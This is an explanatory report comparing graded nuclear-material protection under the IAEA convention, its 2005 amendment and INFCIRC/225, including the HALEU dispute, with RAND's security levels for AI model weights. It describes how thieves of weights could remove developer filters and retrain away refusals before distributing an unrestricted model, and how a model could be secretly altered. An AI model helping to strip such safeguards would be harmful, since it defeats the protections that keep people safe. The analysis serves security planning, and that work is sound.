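# Graded protection of nuclear material and security levels for AI model weights

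## Nuclear material, model weights and protection by degrees

In security rules, nuclear material means plutonium, uranium and thorium in the forms those rules cover. Some of it could be used in a nuclear explosive, but most would first need a great deal of further work, and governments guard it to different degrees. An international treaty and the recommendations of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, call for the strongest protection for the material that would be easiest to turn into a weapon. They call for little beyond ordinary industrial care for natural uranium.

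Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires in training and that encode what it can do. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Many companies that train frontier models (those that match or exceed the most capable models of their time) keep the weights secret. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organization RAND (2024), sets out five security levels, which are the best-known scale for how well companies do this. Both this scale and the nuclear categories are graded, but the nuclear categories rank material by how dangerous it is, while RAND's levels rank security by how strong an attacker it is meant to stop.

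### Why the material is the hard part

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ in mass. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically almost identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass, repeating the process many times. Such plants are large, costly and difficult to build. Most of today's power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Uranium at 20 percent or more counts as highly enriched. High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which some new reactor designs need, is usually enriched to between 5 and just under 20 percent.

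Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. It typically makes up around 1 percent of the used fuel's weight, according to the IAEA's 2018 guide *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities*. Extracting it requires a specialized chemical plant because used fuel is intensely radioactive.

Both routes require industry on the scale of a state, so a group without it has to get the material from someone who has already made it. Lackner and Kara (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, judged that a modern nuclear weapon is probably beyond any non-state group, but that such a group might manage a crude device using publicly available information. If so, keeping methods secret offers rather little protection, and security depends largely on guarding the material. *Frontier AI and Nuclear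 Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, also names access to the material, rather than hazardous knowledge, as the principal bottleneck. Both papers came out of the same series of workshops, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. But the judgement is older than either paper, as Lackner and Kara cite a 2006 article on terrorist weapons by Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier.

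### Theft and sabotage

The two main dangers that IAEA guidance addresses are theft, which it calls unauthorized removal, and sabotage, a deliberate act against a facility or its material that could cause a harmful release of radiation. A saboteur does not need to build anything or carry anything away. The fuel in an ordinary nuclear power station is far too weakly enriched for a bomb, but damage to certain safety systems could spread radiation well beyond the site. To illustrate the scale, Lackner and Kara cite Chernobyl, an accident whose radiation effects remain significant almost forty years later.

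Ranking material by its usefulness in a weapon therefore does not show how dangerous its sabotage would be. The IAEA's *Guidance and considerations for implementation of INFCIRC/225/Rev.3* (1997), a commentary on an earlier edition of its recommendations, states that the table of material categories relates only to theft. For sabotage, the IAEA asks states to grade protection by the size of the possible radiation release.

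Defences against theft and sabotage also differ, mainly in how much time the guards have. A thief has to reach the material and then get it off the site, so barriers that slow his exit help, and outside police may arrive in time. A saboteur only has to reach the pump or the control room. The IAEA observed in 1997 that guards on the site may have to cope alone early in such an attack, because no outside force would arrive fast enough.

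### What a thief gets with the weights

Most people who use a frontier model never touch its weights. They send text to the developer's computers, which run the model and return an answer. Because every request passes through those computers, the developer can screen questions and answers, keep records, limit how much one customer asks and close an account. The weights themselves sit in a data centre as files that run to terabytes. Someone with unthrottled access could nonetheless copy them trivially, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

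A thief who has the files no longer needs the developer, but according to RAND still needs the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the structure into which the weights fit. An attacker may be able to infer it from the weights, and it is harder to keep secret than they are. RAND put the cost of running the model in 2024 at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Training is expensive by comparison, and RAND cites a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. At half a cent per thousand tokens, a thief could generate more than 15 trillion tokens for $78 million. This calculation does not account for how easily the thief could obtain the chips.

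A thief who steals a model's weights can also escape its safeguards. Filters that run separately on the developer's computers are not copied with the weights. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same point about open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, noting that users can trivially disable external safeguards. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests. This training remains in the stolen weights, but more training can undo it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes an adversary who removes these safeguards and then distributes the unrestricted model at scale.

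Open-weight models thus offer the closest available evidence of what could follow a successful theft. Their original developers cannot oversee or control what users do with them, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) explains, and people have already altered many of them to perform harmful tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats stolen weights as a similar risk, potentially without any of the mitigations that developers apply before a deliberate release. Closed models are also more capable on average, but according to the *Singapore Consensus*, advanced open models trail the proprietary frontier by only several months. A stolen model may therefore not stay far ahead of open ones for long, which affects how long it needs protection.

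It is uncertain whether anyone has stolen a frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. These statements are compatible if a leak is not a theft. The lack of confirmed thefts offers little reassurance, because the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public.

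RAND concentrated on weights because they embody the computing power, data and improved methods that make a frontier model hard to build. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium have a similar place in a weapons effort. Stealing weights looks worse in one respect, because a group with the hardware can start using the model, whereas a group that steals plutonium still has the difficult job of building a weapon.

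Nuclear sabotage also has a counterpart in AI, since an intruder could alter or destroy a model without copying it. The RAND study excludes this and deals only with theft, copying and mimicry of weights. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal by Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, adds malicious modification and sabotage to the dangers that a national programme should address.

### Grading, and why nobody guards everything at the top level

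Under the graded approach, protection should be proportionate. The IAEA says requirements should reflect the current threat, the nature of the material, its relative attractiveness and the possible consequences of theft or sabotage. Attractiveness means how useful the stolen material would be to someone who wants a weapon. *Categories of special nuclear material*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), follows the same idea and bases its categories on the material's potential for use in nuclear weapons. Under the NRC's rules, a facility whose high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) is enriched to less than 10 percent must meet the requirements for the lowest of three categories, while one with at least 10 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent must meet those for the middle category.

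Nuclear material is sorted into categories because guards, money and time are limited. According to the IAEA's 1997 guidance, physical protection "requires extensive resources", so regulators need a coherent basis for what they demand of operators. Sites usually can't keep enough guards at every point to meet every threat at once, so they use fences and walls to slow intruders down. Security also has to fit with cost, safety and the soundness of the building. Grading also gives operators an incentive to reduce risk. The IAEA suggests replacing attractive material with less attractive material, and a site that does so may end up in a lower category with cheaper obligations.

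AI companies face similar burdens, though delay makes up a larger share of them. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argued that a company that sharply raises its security on its own will slow its research and product releases. Restricting access to the weights, for example, can hinder employees who need them for their work. RAND's benchmark for its fourth security level also bars devices near the machines that store the weights and builds waiting time into the review of sensitive actions. A commercial model must also stay online to serve customers, so its owner cannot keep it in an isolated room.

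Expertise is scarce too. RAND wants an elite outside team to attack the system even at the third level, along with security staff who have experience of the most persistent intruders. Money alone would not be enough to reach the fifth level. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that current best practice at frontier companies falls short of that level, and that reaching it without losing productivity would take unprecedented coordination. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, therefore call for "productivity-optimised" standards for AI data centres. Some of the work is slow whatever the budget, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would take years. A developer therefore needs some way of ranking models to decide which get the strongest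 protection first.

### Classifying the asset and classifying the attacker

The IAEA ranks nuclear material by element, isotope, quantity and irradiation, and its categories reflect how difficult it would be to make an explosive device from the material. The categories do not depend on who might try to steal it, so two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium are in Category I both in a peaceful country and in one with an armed insurgency.

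RAND's levels have the opposite limitation. They grade a system by the attackers it can withstand and take no account of the model it protects. A system at level 3 can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates and disloyal insiders, and a system at level 5 is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A data centre could be at level 3 whether its model only writes product descriptions or could give substantial help with a biological weapon.

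Neither ranking is enough to determine how much protection an asset needs. A guard may know that a vault holds Category I material without knowing whether to prepare for four armed intruders or forty. An engineer who knows that a network would keep out a criminal gang still has to find out whether its contents need stronger protection. A full scheme needs a classification of assets by danger, a classification of attackers by strength, and a rule that sets how strong an attacker each class of asset must be protected against.

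Nuclear practice has all of these, so the categories are only part of the system. The state assesses who might attack. For Category I material, the IAEA advises the state to base its requirements on a design basis threat, an official description of the attackers that a site's protection must be designed to defeat. A national authority then sets the objectives or requirements that protection must meet for each category.

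The link between the asset and its level of protection is looser for model weights. RAND excludes models whose weights are not critical to secure, but it does not rank the rest, and it calls the assessment of large-scale risk from models a nascent field. It looks instead to AI companies' voluntary policies, which set capability thresholds. These are stated abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. The difference in starting point is understandable. The physical properties of plutonium are well known and do not change, which makes them a stable basis for a table. Security specialists have very little experience of ranking models, although they have long ranked attackers.

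The comparison between the material categories and RAND's levels is this report's own analysis, as is the likeness between weights and weapon-usable material. The sources discussed here propose neither. RAND relates its levels to computing standards, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and lists nuclear sites among organizations that invested heavily in security but still suffered severe breaches. Lackner and Kara and the Frontier Model Forum do bring AI and nuclear security together, but they ask whether a model could help someone steal from or sabotage a nuclear site. On the nuclear side, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) has urged governments to compare their practice with advances in other sectors as the IAEA updates its guidance, a general recommendation that covers this kind of comparison.

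Writers on AI policy do compare AI with nuclear technology as a whole, but this broader comparison has critics. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) found the differences more significant than the similarities, because AI development is spread across tens of firms and countries, which makes it much harder to contain. It recommended norms of responsible behaviour over attempts to lock development down. That objection applies more strongly to plans to stop the technology from spreading than to the narrower idea that a company with a dangerous model should guard it in proportion to the danger. Even so, many companies would have to do this, under different governments.

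## The treaty, its 2005 amendment and the IAEA recommendations

Civil nuclear material is also spread across many operators and governments, and two sets of international rules cover its protection. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is a treaty that binds the states that join it, but it contains little detail about guards or alarms. That detail is in the IAEA's recommendations, usually called INFCIRC/225 after their document number (INFCIRC is short for "information circular"). The recommendations are binding only once a state writes them into its own law or into an agreement with another state.

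### The recommendations up to 1999

In 1972 the IAEA's Director General convened a panel of experts, who wrote a booklet of recommendations on physical protection. A second group revised it, and the IAEA published the result in 1975 as INFCIRC/225. The IAEA published further revisions in 1977, 1989, 1993 and 1999. All the editions address governments, which are free to depart from the recommendations. The 1989 edition, *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material*, describes its guidance as "not mandatory upon a State".

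From early on, the guidance applied to material in use, in storage and in transport, whether or not a shipment crossed a border. The IAEA's list of editions of *The Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* describes those of 1977, 1993 and 1999 as covering material "whether peaceful or military". The preface of 1989 explains why an international body advises on what is otherwise a domestic matter. Each government has sole responsibility for protecting its own material, but other states have an interest in whether it does so, because a group could steal plutonium in one country and use it in another.

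Sabotage became more important over these revisions. One aim of the 1989 revision was to treat it as seriously as theft, and the 1999 edition gave it a separate chapter. That edition was also the first to include the design basis threat, according to *Developments in The IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document* (Everton, Bayer and Carlson, 2010), a paper from Australia's nuclear safeguards office.

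### A convention about shipments

The treaty began with a 1975 resolution of the IAEA's General Conference, which called for more cooperation on physical protection. As Bowen, Cottee and colleagues (2016) recount in *Nuclear Security Briefing Book*, the original idea was a treaty covering all non-military nuclear material, the facilities that hold it and its transport. Negotiators narrowed this to civil material in international transport. They finished in October 1979, and the treaty opened for signature on 3 March 1980. It needed 21 ratifications and entered into force on 8 February 1987.

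*The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (1980), published by the IAEA, covers plutonium, enriched uranium, natural uranium other than ore, and uranium-233, a weapon-usable isotope that reactors can make from thorium. It exempts plutonium that is very largely plutonium-238. During international transport, each party must "as far as practicable" protect covered material at the levels set in an annex for Categories I, II and III. This duty applies on the party's territory and on its ships and aircraft carrying the material to or from that state.

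The convention also influences states that have not joined, because they must accept its standard of protection for each shipment of nuclear material to or from a party. A party may not export nuclear material without assurances that the material will be protected during transport as the annex requires, and it needs the same assurances before importing material from a non-party.

These levels did not apply to material that stayed inside a country. The treaty set a level of protection for plutonium while it was shipped overseas for a few weeks, but none for the decades it might then spend in a national store.

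The treaty concentrated on transport for a practical reason. A ship carrying plutonium between two countries may call at a port in a third and fly the flag of a fourth, so no single government can protect the cargo along its whole route. In its 1989 preface, the IAEA also singled out transport across frontiers as a case where one state's security depends on what others do. Sovereignty probably mattered too, since a store of plutonium is under one government's control. Article 2 preserves the parties' sovereign rights over domestic use, storage and transport except where they have made an express commitment.

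The original convention dealt far more fully with the aftermath of a domestic theft than with its prevention. Parties must criminalize the theft, robbery, embezzlement and extortion of civil nuclear material, as well as threats to kill or seriously injure people with it, even when nothing crosses a border. If a suspect is on a party's territory, that party must either extradite the person or submit the case to its own prosecutors. After a theft, parties must alert other states that appear to be concerned and, if a state asks, help recover the material "to the maximum feasible extent".

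### What the amendment added

Around 1999 several parties, including Australia, began pressing the IAEA to consider whether the convention needed revision. In May 2001 an expert meeting reported "a clear need to strengthen the international physical protection regime" and recommended an amendment with a statement of principles drawn from the 1999 recommendations. This recommendation came before the attacks of 11 September, although drafting began only in December 2001. The IAEA's Board of Governors adopted twelve such Fundamental Principles in September 2001. According to NTI, a diplomatic conference adopted the amendment in July 2005.

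The IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* adds "and Nuclear Facilities" to the treaty's title and extends the protection duties to peaceful nuclear material in domestic use, storage and transport, and to nuclear facilities. The European Commission (2006) explained that the amended treaty covers a facility if it produces, processes, uses, handles, stores or disposes of nuclear material and if damage or interference there could release significant amounts of radiation. According to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*, the amendment also covers crimes of smuggling and sabotage, and provides for states to share information and assistance when sabotage occurs.

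Each party to the amendment must establish a physical protection regime, with laws to govern it and an authority to implement them. It must also apply Fundamental Principles A to L "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". Principle A makes the state entirely responsible for protection within its borders, and Principle B covers its responsibility during international transport. Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Security Recommendations on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Materials* (2012) reproduces Principle C, under which national law should provide for licensing, inspection and effective sanctions. Principle D concerns the authority, and Principle E gives licence holders the prime responsibility for protecting their own sites. Principle F covers security culture, and Principle G requires protection to follow the state's current evaluation of the threat. Principle H is the graded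 approach. Principle I calls for defence in depth, so that an intruder who gets through one layer of protection still faces another. The last three cover quality assurance, contingency plans and confidentiality.

Inside a country, the amended treaty requires a graded approach but leaves the state to decide what protection each grade requires. The principles don't specify quantities of material or types of fencing. The annex's levels still apply to international transport.

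The amendment took almost eleven years to enter into force. Two thirds of the convention's parties had to accept it, so the target rose as more states joined. In May 2010 there were 143 parties and a target of 96, but only 36 had accepted the amendment. By 2016 there were 152 parties and a target of 102. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 20 No. 15* reported a rush of approvals just before the last of the four Nuclear Security Summits, leaders' meetings that US President Barack Obama had begun in 2010. Nicaragua became the 102nd state to accept the amendment on 8 April 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016), and it took effect a month later. The amendment binds only the parties that have accepted it; the others remain under the 1980 text.

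### Revision 5

While the amendment was awaiting ratifications, the IAEA revised its recommendations to match it. The fifth revision, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), is still the edition that states use. It is written for governments and their regulators and covers civil material and facilities, whereas the scope of earlier editions was "peaceful or military".

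Revision 5 has four objectives: preventing theft, recovering missing material, preventing sabotage and limiting the radiation harm if sabotage succeeds. Everton and colleagues considered the draft an evolution of the 1999 text. They pointed out that the words "terrorism" and "terrorist" do not occur in it, although it was the first revision since the 2001 attacks. They thought the design basis threat already gave states enough flexibility to plan for terrorists. The draft did add a warning about attackers who are willing to die, and for the first time it named mock armed attacks as a way to test the protection of Category I material. It also graded the threat assessment itself, letting states use a simpler one where the material is less sensitive.

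### Different measures for theft and sabotage

Principle H lists the factors the IAEA usually uses for grading: the threat, the material's nature and attractiveness, and the consequences of theft or sabotage. It gives no formula for combining them. In practice, IAEA guidance weights them differently for theft and for sabotage.

Protection against theft depends mainly on the material's category. In 1989 the IAEA called the material itself the primary factor in deciding on measures against unauthorized removal. The state then considers where the material is and what threat it faces.

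The IAEA had already recommended in 1989 that any facility at risk of sabotage be adequately protected, "regardless of the categorization of nuclear materials therein contained". It named reactors, stores of irradiated fuel, reprocessing plants (which extract plutonium from used fuel) and factories that make fuel with plutonium. Because the hazard depends on the threat and on a plant's design and safety features, the IAEA wanted safety and security specialists to jointly assess each plant.

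Revision 5 has a fuller procedure, in which the state first decides what radiological consequences it would regard as unacceptable. An analysis of each facility then estimates the consequences of sabotage, assuming that the attack succeeds and that neither security nor emergency measures reduce the harm. This assumption prevents the circular conclusion that a site needs less protection because it already has good guards. If the estimated consequences are below the state's limit, the operator still has to control access to safety equipment. If they are above it, the operator must identify and protect the equipment and material that a saboteur could use to cause them. The state grades the consequences above its limit and assigns stronger protection to the more serious cases.

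A site can also rank high for theft and low for sabotage, the reverse of an ordinary power station. Fresh highly enriched uranium may be in Category I, but it is only weakly radioactive, so scattering it would do relatively little harm.

Some thieves might want to scatter stolen material instead of building a bomb. The weapon-based quantities are a poor guide to this risk, because much smaller amounts of plutonium could cause alarm and contamination. The 1989 recommendations allowed a state that found a credible threat of dispersal to apply the requirements of any category to any quantity of plutonium. Revision 5 also treats theft for dispersal as a separate danger.

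AI models could need more than one ranking for a similar reason. A model with modest abilities might be worth little to a thief, but if it helped to run an electricity grid, someone who secretly altered it could do great damage. A scale based on what a thief could do with the weights would not measure that risk.

### Who is bound, and who checks

The treaty applies only to peaceful uses, both in its original form and as amended. The 1980 preamble records an understanding that states already protect military material stringently and will continue to do so, but it does not oblige them to. This leaves a large amount of military material outside the treaty's protection duties. Bowen and colleagues cite estimates of 1,345 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 500 tonnes of separated plutonium worldwide in January 2013, in civil and military programmes combined.

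The treaty also does not provide for international inspectors to check guards and fences. IAEA inspectors visit civil nuclear sites to verify that governments are not diverting material to weapons. The 1989 recommendations state that the agency has no responsibility for supervising or controlling a state's physical protection. Principle C makes the state itself responsible for inspection. Parties to the convention must report the laws that give effect to it, but they may withhold information that would jeopardize the protection of the material. This secrecy is reasonable, since a description of a site's defences would help an attacker, but it also means that other governments can read a country's rules without knowing whether its sites follow them.

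Since 1995, states have been able to ask the IAEA's International Physical Protection Advisory Service to send experts to review their arrangements. Bowen and colleagues still see the convention's lack of a verification mechanism as a challenge to its implementation. The convention allows parties to take disputes to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of this when it joins.

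Governments have given the recommendations legal force by writing them into agreements and regulations. All of Australia's uranium supply agreements require both sides to apply INFCIRC/225 to the material, and the United States and Canada have similar agreements. A US regulation on nuclear exports requires protection in the receiving country to be at least comparable to what Revision 5 of INFCIRC/225 recommends. Some agreements also allow limited checks. Under a US-Indian arrangement on reprocessing, visitors can observe the perimeter and access points of listed plants, visit their alarm stations and prepare a confidential joint report.

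A country without such an agreement can use the recommendations more loosely. *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (Lackner, 2025) reports that many regulators describe their states as following the spirit of the guidance but not its exact wording. This is especially common in advanced nuclear states that set performance goals for operators instead of prescribing each measure. The looser approach may produce better security at a particular site, but it makes countries harder to compare.

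### Membership and revision in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the convention had 165 parties, and 138 of them had also joined the amendment, according to the IAEA. The other 27 had no treaty duty to protect material in domestic storage to any particular standard. Mongolia was the most recent party to join the amendment, in April 2025.

The original convention had a review conference in 1992, where the 35 parties present unanimously expressed full support for it. The first review conference on the amended treaty met in Vienna from 28 March to 1 April 2022. No review conference took place in 2025 or 2026, and the IAEA has scheduled the second on the amended treaty for April 2027.

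The recommendations are changing sooner. The IAEA began a review of its main nuclear security publications in 2019, and at the end of 2024 a committee of member states approved proposals to revise four of them, including Revision 5. Technical experts started meeting on the new texts in early 2025. The planned changes are fairly modest and include clearer definitions and more on insiders, computer security and new technologies. Computer security is the most obvious gap. Lackner found only two mentions of cyber attack in Revision 5 and no use of the term "computer security".

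Matthew Bunn and others have called for a more extensive revision that incorporates the results of the Nuclear Security Summits. Lackner prefers a limited one, because all member states have to agree to the text and states can adopt a few changes faster than many. Because the new edition also needs to remain usable for at least ten years, Lackner would leave most details of particular technologies to lower-level guidance that the IAEA updates more often. The new edition will apply automatically under agreements that follow every future revision of INFCIRC/225, but under agreements that cite a particular edition, the new edition will have no legal effect until the governments concerned adopt it.

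## How the nuclear category table works

The IAEA has revised its recommendations five times, but the quantities that separate Categories I, II and III are still those in the annex to the 1980 convention. The NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110*, part of the US rules on nuclear exports, reproduces the table from Revision 5. Without the row for irradiated fuel, and with uranium measured by the uranium-235 it contains, the limits are:

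| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | Over 500 g, under 2 kg | Over 15 g, up to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20 percent or more | 5 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 5 kg | Over 15 g, up to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to at least 10 but under 20 percent | None | 10 kg or more | Over 1 kg, under 10 kg |
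| Uranium-235, enriched above natural but under 10 percent | None | None | 10 kg or more |

### Reading the table

An operator finds the row for the material and then the column for the quantity. Nearly all plutonium belongs in the first row, whether from a weapons programme or power-station fuel. The exception is plutonium that is more than 80 percent plutonium-238, an isotope so hot that engineers use its heat to power spacecraft.

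For uranium, the operator also measures the enrichment, which determines the row of the table. Multiplying the uranium's weight by its enrichment gives the weight of uranium-235. The IAEA's 1997 guidance gives two examples. A lot of 15 kg of uranium fuel enriched to 20 percent contains 3 kg of uranium-235, and a lot of 10 kg enriched to 90 percent contains 9 kg. The 10 kg lot is therefore in Category I and the 15 kg lot is in Category II.

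The lowest level of protection in the table is "prudent management practice", which the IAEA explains as normal industrial security and safety. Natural uranium, depleted uranium (what is left after enrichment), thorium and quantities too small for Category III need only this level, as does waste from which nobody could practicably recover the material, such as waste melted into glass.

The table's only other input is irradiation, which can lower the category of used fuel. A kilogram of uranium-235 counts the same in pure metal as in finished fuel. Some national systems add attractiveness levels to account for such differences.

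### What each category requires

The convention's annex sets minimum measures for storage during an international shipment, and the NRC's *Appendix E to Part 73* reproduces them word for word. Category III material must be stored in an area with controlled access. Category II also requires constant surveillance by guards or electronic devices, and a physical barrier around the area with a limited number of controlled entry points. Category I further restricts entry to people whose trustworthiness the authorities have established, and the guards must be in close communication with response forces, the police or soldiers who would confront an attacker.

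Categories II and III have the same requirements in transit. The sender, receiver and carrier must make arrangements in advance and agree when, where and how responsibility for the cargo will be transferred. Category I shipments also need escorts who watch the material constantly and can quickly contact response forces. For shipments of more than 500 kg of natural uranium, the sender must give notice of the mode of transport and expected arrival time, and the receiver must confirm delivery.

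For permanent sites, the IAEA described a similar progression in 1997. A fence or wall encloses a "protected area" around any building with Category I or II quantities. Sensors and cameras cover this boundary, preferably with clear ground on both sides so that guards can see what set off an alarm. Guards search people and vehicles for nuclear material on the way out and, preferably, for tools or weapons on the way in. Category I material also needs an "inner area", with walls strong enough to delay intruders until an effective response arrives. Ideally it has a single entrance, which staff lock and alarm whenever the area is empty.

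The categories differ in the purpose of their defences as well as the number. According to Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) in *Science*, Category II protection in the US system aims to detect a theft early, whereas Category I protection has to prevent it. An operator who detects the theft of Category II material soon enough can leave the pursuit to the police.

### Working out the category of a holding

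Suppose a laboratory has 4.9 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90 percent, which is a Category II holding. If it receives another 100 g of uranium-235, the total reaches 5.0 kg and the holding moves to Category I. The extra 100 g makes little difference to what a thief could do, but the laboratory now needs the inner area, and it needs escorts if it ships the whole holding abroad.

Operators cannot avoid a higher category by dividing material into smaller lots in the same store. For example, three lots of highly enriched uranium, each containing 2 kg of uranium-235, would each be in Category II alone, but stored together they count as one 6 kg holding, which is in Category I.

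Material in separate buildings is harder to classify. The IAEA's 2018 guide gives the example of two buildings inside one protected area, each with 4 kg of highly enriched uranium. If an attacker could take all 8 kg in one attack, both buildings should have Category I protection. The operator can argue against adding the quantities together if each location has its own protection system and the guards could counter attacks on all of them. The argument is stronger if different groups of employees run the locations, because one disloyal employee then has access to only part of the material. The operator may also estimate how much an attacker could collect in a given time. These exceptions, which are not in the table, make the category depend partly on a judgement about attackers.

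Different materials in one place also have to be added up, and the IAEA lets each state choose the formula. US regulations take the weight of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium and add 2.5 times the combined weight of plutonium and uranium-233. The multiplier matches the table, where the Category I limit is 5 kg for uranium-235 and 2 kg for plutonium or uranium-233. A total of 5 kg or more is a "formula quantity", the US term for Category I. A store with 3 kg of uranium-235 and 1 kg of plutonium comes to 5.5 kg and is in Category I, although neither material would be alone.

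HALEU does not enter Category I at any quantity. At 19.75 percent enrichment, a holding enters Category II at about 51 kg of uranium, which contains 10 kg of uranium-235. A tonne contains 197.5 kg of uranium-235, almost forty times the Category I threshold for highly enriched uranium, but is still in Category II.

### The dispute over HALEU

Kemp and colleagues argued that this treatment of HALEU is a mistake. According to their history of the 20 percent line, the US Atomic Energy Commission concluded in 1954, from studies at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, that uranium enriched to less than 10 percent could not be used in weapons in any quantity. Uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent had "weapon significance" in large enough quantities. The commission therefore allowed exports of uranium enriched up to 20 percent, but only in quantities too small to have that significance. US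 regulators left out the quantity limit when they later wrote security rules for domestic users. In 1979 the NRC set 20 percent as the lower limit for weapon-usable uranium in its physical protection rule.

The reasons for the change remain classified, but Kemp and colleagues suggested some. HALEU was rare, and a single research reactor had too little of it for a weapon. Regulators thought it implausible that thieves would rob several reactors at once. The industry representatives who advised the commission also expected future reactors to run on plutonium, which would have made HALEU a minor concern. That did not happen, and the US government is now funding more than ten reactor concepts whose cores would contain several hundred to many thousands of kilograms of HALEU.

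Kemp and colleagues estimated from published data that uranium enriched above about 12 percent could be used in a practical weapon. They estimated that a Hiroshima-scale explosion would need between several hundred kilograms and about a tonne of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent. They also cited 1984 congressional testimony by J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, that uranium was weapon-usable down to 10 percent enrichment. They asked for a new study by the weapons laboratories, with independent review. In the meantime, they favoured either limiting power-reactor fuel to 10 to 12 percent enrichment or giving Category I protection to security-relevant quantities of more highly enriched fuel.

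These two remedies address different dangers. Category I guards could stop a gang from stealing fuel, but not a government from using its own fuel in a bomb, which was the other danger the article described. Only a lower enrichment limit would keep the material out of that government's hands.

Within months, the American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, replied that research reactors had used HALEU for over sixty years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It credited this to IAEA inspections, material accounting and physical protection. It also argued that making a weapon from HALEU would be highly complex, and impossible with some types of fuel. The record is reassuring about research reactors, but it is weak evidence about power reactors with far larger cores, and Kemp and colleagues thought it was the quantity of fuel that had changed.

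The society's other main objection was that states had agreed on the existing definitions through the IAEA, so the United States should not change them alone. This is a stronger objection to a new enrichment limit than to better guards, because the IAEA described its recommendations in 1997 as a baseline, which a country can exceed at home without asking anyone else to change the table.

Researchers also disagree about the effects of a lower enrichment limit. In *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, Cosgrove and Read (2024) found the case for a lower limit unconvincing in several respects. They wanted regulators to set the maximum enrichment by weighing risks against benefits, and thought lowering it would have a real effect on nuclear technology. Kemp and colleagues expected only modest economic consequences for many reactor designs.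 Designers have practical reasons to prefer more uranium-235. Very small reactors, for example, use neutrons so inefficiently that they need HALEU to start.

Another reply concerned the form of the fuel. Some reactors would use HALEU in tiny coated particles packed into pebbles about the size of a billiard ball. According to *Reducing Proliferation Risks with High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuels in Reactors*, a thief would need around 150,000 pebbles, about two years' supply for such a reactor, before one weapon was even theoretically possible. At the same amount of uranium per pebble, Category II begins at roughly 7,600 pebbles. The same uranium threshold would apply to HALEU metal, which a thief could carry off far more easily.

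The US government took a middle position. *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks* (Hruby, 2025) lists reactor type, enrichment, quantity and fuel form as important factors in evaluating proliferation risk. Hruby headed the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear arsenal. She said the agency was finalizing plans to commission a National Academies report, and noted that both sides had recommended that her agency evaluate the risk. Much of the relevant work is classified, so outsiders may never be able to check the technical answer.

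Lyman, who co-wrote the *Science* article, has since proposed a specific threshold. In *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*, Lyman (2025) cited public reports by US national laboratories that describe the direct use of HALEU in weapons as impractical but not impossible. Using public data and computer codes, he recommended protection similar to Category I for HALEU containing about 20 kg or more of uranium-235, which is about 100 kg of uranium at 19.75 percent enrichment. This rule would keep the table's structure and fill one of its empty cells.

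### What US regulators have proposed

US regulators have moved towards stronger protection for HALEU without putting it in Category I. In June, the NRC (2026) published a proposed rule that would revise much of its security regulation, including the requirements for Category II material, which date from 1979. After the attacks of September 2001, the agency ordered extra measures at fuel facilities with Category I and Category III quantities. Only research and other non-power reactors had Category II quantities at the time, and the NRC dealt with those through individual letters. It never developed additional measures specific to Category II, so companies now planning to make or use HALEU still face the 1979 requirements.

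The proposal would require a site with Category II material to detect a theft promptly, whereas the existing standard is early detection. The site would also have to delay bulk theft, analyse its own weak points and provide defence in depth. Delaying bulk theft suits HALEU particularly well because a thief would need to move so much of it. The NRC could add or remove measures at a site according to its risk. Operators that comply with the existing rules would not have to change anything.

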